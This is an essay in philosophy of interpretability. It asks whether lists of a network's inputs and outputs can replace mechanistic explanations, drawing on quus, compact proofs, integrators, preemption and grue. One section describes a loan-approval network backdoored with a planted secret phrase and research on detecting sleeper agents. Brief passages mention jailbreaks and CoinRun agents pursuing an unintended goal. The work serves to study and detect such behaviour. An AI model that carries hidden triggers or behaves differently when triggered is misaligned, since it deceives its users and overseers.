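The sceptic agrees that 68 + 57 is 125, but asks what makes it true that someone meant addition when a different function, quus, also fits every sum she has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* quotes Paul Boghossian's remark that such arguments apply to anything with content, mental or not. If so, they also apply to the claim that a state in a network represents a sum.

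Suppose a network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a researcher tests it on all 3,249 pairs in which both numbers are below 57. "It adds" and "it computes quus" fit the results equally well. She can easily complete the list by running the remaining 6,751 pairs, including 68 and 57. If the network gives the sum for every pair, quus is ruled out.

But another bent rule could agree with addition up to 99 and return 5 for anything larger. Kripke made this point about calculating machines, which can accept only finitely many numbers. The defender of lists can reply that the network has no behaviour above 99, so the accurate claim is that it adds numbers up to 99. That seems a small concession. Someone who wants to make the larger claim might say that the network would add longer numbers if it had room for more digits, but this has the same difficulty as imagining Floyd with more memory.

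*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from quus, that a model based only on finitely many past uses can't capture the meaning of any expression. This seems to prove too much, since children also learn "plus" from finitely many examples. A trained network also has more than its examples, because its weights produce a definite output for 68 and 57 even if the training data would have allowed a different one.

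In practice, researchers rarely worry about quus, but they often need to know whether a finding will hold for prompts they haven't tried. *Position* sorts the evidence into three grades, using refusal as its example:

1. Some activations predict which prompts a model refuses. This shows that refusal can be read off that layer, but not that the model represents or computes it there.
2. Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows an effect under the conditions tested, but not that it will carry over to a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusal).
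3. A certain change would have made the model refuse one particular jailbreak that succeeded. This still supports no conclusion about other prompts without a model of how the causes fit together.

*Position* treats evidence of the third grade as very hard to get. This looks too pessimistic for a network that always gives the same output for the same input, because a researcher can rerun the prompt with the activations changed. The hard part is generalizing to other prompts, which even the best evidence about one prompt doesn't justify.

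Inferring an explanation from a list of inputs and outputs requires assumptions. In *Position*'s example, one kind of autoencoder can provably recover concepts such as sentiment from pairs of texts that differ in them. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method can't separate the two. *Position* also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. It attributes this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

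Replacing an explanation with a list of observed inputs and outputs loses the explanation's predictions about new cases. A complete list would leave nothing to predict about the network as it stands, but nobody will ever have a complete list for a language model.

### Proofs that are shorter than the list

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how much computation an explanation saves. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to test them all. Doing so proves a network's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the networks, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

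Each network's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and then copies what it attends to. A *compact proof* uses knowledge of a network's mechanism to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation. Wherever the explanation leaves something unspecified, the proof assumes the case that would lower the network's accuracy most.

One of these proofs relies on the attention head averaging its inputs. Instead of checking the input 5, 20, 50, 31 directly, the proof checks inputs that have the same largest number and the same last number but contain at most one of 5 and 20. If the network gets all of those right, it must get the original input right too. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³. Shorter proofs also use the fact that small numbers get very little attention, and treat all numbers well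 below the largest as a single worst case.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers together | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. Part of the weakness comes from the method of proof, because without one algebraic trick, a proof of about the same length would lower the guarantee in the last row to 34.9%. The quality of the explanation also mattered, since among proofs of the same kind and length, guarantees tended to be higher for networks whose attention matched the simple description more closely.

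With 20 numbers instead of four, there are 2¹²⁰ possible inputs. Running the model on all of them would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The second kind of proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

A defender of lists can rightly say that this is still a fact about the list, that at least 88.4% of its entries are correct, and that the mechanism only saves labour. But nobody could have proved this fact by going through the entries. If an estimate is enough, sampling does better. Gross and colleagues sampled inputs and put the accuracy at 99.5%, which is presumably much closer to the truth. The proof is useful when someone needs a guarantee that also covers the inputs nobody sampled.

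Explanations can also leave out something that the list contains. Gross and colleagues replaced three of a network's matrices with simpler approximations. The errors were small, but assuming that they combined in the worst possible way made the guarantee about the network's accuracy worthless. The errors don't combine that badly in the actual network, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why not. If this is right, people can learn some facts about a network's accuracy only by running it.

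Wu and colleagues also wrote compact proofs for the networks that combine shuffles. When they examined the networks for which they could guarantee nothing, many didn't fit the explanation. Some lacked part of the set of neurons it requires. They also repeated the interventions that Stander's group had used to support the coset reading, this time on a network where that reading can't be true, and got results in the same direction. So a successful proof was stronger evidence for an explanation than those interventions were. A failed proof shows less, because the explanation may be correct but too incomplete to prove anything.

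People had to design those proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a *crosscoder*, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers at once. The resulting guarantees can be informative for a single layer but are still useless for a whole model.

Researchers usually read a language model's features off a stand-in such as a sparse autoencoder, so the labels are only as good as the match between the stand-in and the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved an upper limit on the mismatch near each sentence they tested. The limit holds throughout a continuous region of activations around the sentence, which includes versions with synonyms swapped in. No list of runs could establish such a limit, because the region contains infinitely many points.

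In GPT-2, the mismatch grew so large in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features can be interpreted at all. Retraining one stand-in with the proof in mind lowered the limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay among the top 20 when the wording changed. This may be partly due to the model itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time.

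### Why a shorter calculation isn't always an explanation

A full trace of a network's computation, with every weight, multiplication and intermediate result, would be a complete and straightforward explanation of an output, but it would hardly help anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers already know essentially everything about networks at this level without understanding them. They connect understanding with compression. Someone who understands a swinging pendulum can replace a long table of positions with an equation and a starting point, and predict later positions from these. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they recommend compact proofs as a test because these reward both accuracy and simplicity.

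Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. In a study from the Alignment Research Center, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated a network's average output from its weights without running any inputs. They tracked the approximate distribution of the activations from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

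These networks had random weights, so training hadn't given any neuron a function. The calculation was shorter than going through cases, though it gave estimates rather than guarantees, and it contained no claim about what any component does. Saving work therefore can't be all that a claim about function adds to a list.

### "It's an integrator"

Suppose a device keeps a running total of the numbers it receives. Given 2, 2, 0 and −1 in order, it returns 2, 4, 4 and 3. Listed as separate pairs, these inputs and outputs seem inconsistent, because the same input gives 2 the first time and 4 the second, but all four pairs make sense to someone who knows that the device keeps a running total.

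A device that adds up its input over time is an *integrator*, and some neuroscientists think the brain uses one to keep track of eye movements. Egan, in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, argues that recognising a familiar mapping like this gives some understanding of what might otherwise be "a heterogeneous collection of input-output pairs". It also lets scientists predict what the device will do far beyond the data they have. Egan's opponents hold that a model explains a capacity only if its variables correspond to parts of the underlying mechanism. She thinks calling a device an integrator can explain something even before anyone knows its parts.

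This example doesn't clearly favour either side in the dispute about lists. If a mapping is just its set of input–output pairs (here each input is a whole sequence, since the output depends on what came before), a defender of lists can say that calling it integration added no fact about the device. But the name let the scientist use everything she already knew about integration. For example, she knows that a small constant error in the input will add up to a large error in the output. The list contains this growing error too, but someone without the idea of a running total would have no reason to look for it.

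Egan would answer that scientists specify the mapping intensionally, usually by giving a rule for computing it, and that the rule is what lets them predict new cases. That seems right if they have only the observed list. If they had the complete list, the rule would no longer add predictions and would only improve their understanding. This fits Strawson's view that what explains a fact depends partly on what people already know.

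Egan also describes a gap in explanation that understanding the mapping better wouldn't fill. On David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of seeing calculates how quickly brightness changes across an image. This helps an animal see only because, in our surroundings, sharp changes in brightness often mark the edges of objects or changes in depth. That is a fact about the world outside the animal, so it doesn't appear in any list of the visual system's inputs and outputs, or of interventions on it. A longer list could include the surroundings too, but then it would no longer be a list about the component.

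Integration also turned up inside one of the networks that do modular addition. The pizza procedure has to double an angle, and Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the network does this by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, call that approach a "null interpretation" because it gives no understanding of how the doubling happens. They found that the relevant layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, with one neuron for each rectangle. For a circle with spacing k, the neurons approximate this integral:

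∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

The left side of the formula takes half the total angle, and the right side gives the whole angle. Each neuron has its own value of φ. Yip and colleagues had noticed that the angle in a neuron's output weights was almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights. The φ and 2φ in the formula explain what would otherwise look like a strange coincidence. The values of φ are also spread roughly evenly around the circle, as they should be for the rectangles to cover the whole curve.

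Egan calls a device an integrator to specify which mapping it computes. Here the mapping was already known, and integration is the method the layer uses to compute it. A list of the layer's inputs and outputs shows that the angle doubles, but not that the layer uses rectangles to integrate. The weights do hint at the rectangles, and a list of interventions would reflect those weights. Even so, 512 neurons with two angles each would look like unrelated numbers to anyone who didn't think of integration.

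### The same output for different reasons

Suppose a bank's network approves any loan application that shows a high income or contains a secret phrase, which a dishonest employee planted in the training data. One applicant has a high income and uses the phrase. A complete list of the network's inputs and outputs shows that she was approved and would have been approved with either one alone, but it doesn't show which one led to her approval.

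There may be a fact about this, depending on how the network works. A phrase-first network looks for the phrase, and its income state can turn on only if the phrase state is off. An income-first network does the reverse. Both approve the loan if either state is on. This is what happens with the applicant who has both:

| | Phrase-first network | Income-first network |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase state | on | off |
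| Income state | off | on |
| Output | approve | approve |
| Output with the phrase state forced off | approve | approve |
| Output with the income state forced off | approve | approve |
| Output with both forced off | reject | reject |

Forcing one state off has no effect on the output because the other state is already on or turns on instead. Philosophers call this *preemption*. The two networks give the same output for every application and every way of forcing these two states on or off, so someone who adds these interventions to the list but records only the final outputs still can't tell the networks apart.

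The first two rows do distinguish them, so the list has to include the intermediate states. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, which they contrast with merely producing the same outputs. A defender of lists can accept this definition, because it compares values one input at a time. A list of only inputs and outputs therefore loses the reasons for particular outputs, but a list that includes the intermediate states can preserve them.

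Researchers working on *mechanistic anomaly detection* try to detect such differences in practice. Roughly, they study how a network produces its outputs on trusted inputs, then flag a new input if the network reaches an ordinary-looking output in an unusual way. They hope this will expose *sleeper agents*, models that behave normally until some trigger appears. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports early signs that the way features combine inside such models could help reveal them.

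A detector of this kind needs a standard for deciding when a network has produced its output for a different reason. Every new input produces slightly different numbers inside the network, and an honest application from someone in an unusual profession might look odder than one with the secret phrase. The list contains all these differences but doesn't mark which ones amount to a different reason.

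### Whether a rule is only an abbreviation

A defender of lists can reply to all these complaints that a rule, like a feature label, only abbreviates a list of cases. This would explain why a rule can be so useful without adding any facts about the network.

Many rules can abbreviate the same list. "Add 1" and "add 2, then subtract 1" give the same output for every input, and an observed list can be continued in endlessly many ways. Which rule is shortest depends on the language used to state the rules, as Nelson Goodman's "grue" example shows, so length alone can't determine which rule is right.

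Goodman called a thing *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Before that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, the first one examined after the date will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. Which word needs a longer definition that mentions a date depends on the language. In English it is "grue", which makes "grue" seem the worse choice. In a language with basic words for "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before the date and to green things otherwise, it would be "green", defined as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

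The same can happen with sums. Let the *bent sum* of two numbers be their sum if both are below 57, and one more than their sum otherwise. Someone who starts with bent sums can define the ordinary sum as the bent sum if both numbers are below 57, and one less otherwise. The two definitions are equally long. (Quus isn't symmetrical in this way, because its answer is 5 for so many pairs that nobody could recover the larger sums from it.)

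Mathematicians have a partial reply. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs that produce the same data differ in length by at most the length of a program that translates between the languages. This limit stays the same however long the data are. So the choice of language can't matter much when one rule is enormously shorter than another, but it can easily decide between rules whose lengths are close, such as "green" and "grue", or the sum rule and the two-question rule.

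The length of a proof also depends on the formal system it is written in. A set of slides on compact proofs, *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, sets the goal of minimising proof length "in any formal system". Taken literally, this would allow a one-line proof in a system with an axiom stating how accurate one particular network is. Gross and colleagues avoid this by requiring a general argument that their method never overstates the accuracy of *any* network. With that requirement, the difference between two minutes of computation and 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3 doesn't depend on notation.

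Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have already used successfully to predict new cases. "Green" has a long record of such use, and "grue" has none. That record is a fact about speakers, so no list of emeralds includes it.

But human habits may be a poor guide to networks. If a network has been trained only on sums of numbers below 57, its output for 68 and 57 depends on its weights, not on which rule people find easier to state. To find out what it does with larger numbers, researchers have to run it on some of them or work out how it adds. Agents in CoinRun learned to run right, although the rule their trainers intended, "get the coin", is just as short.
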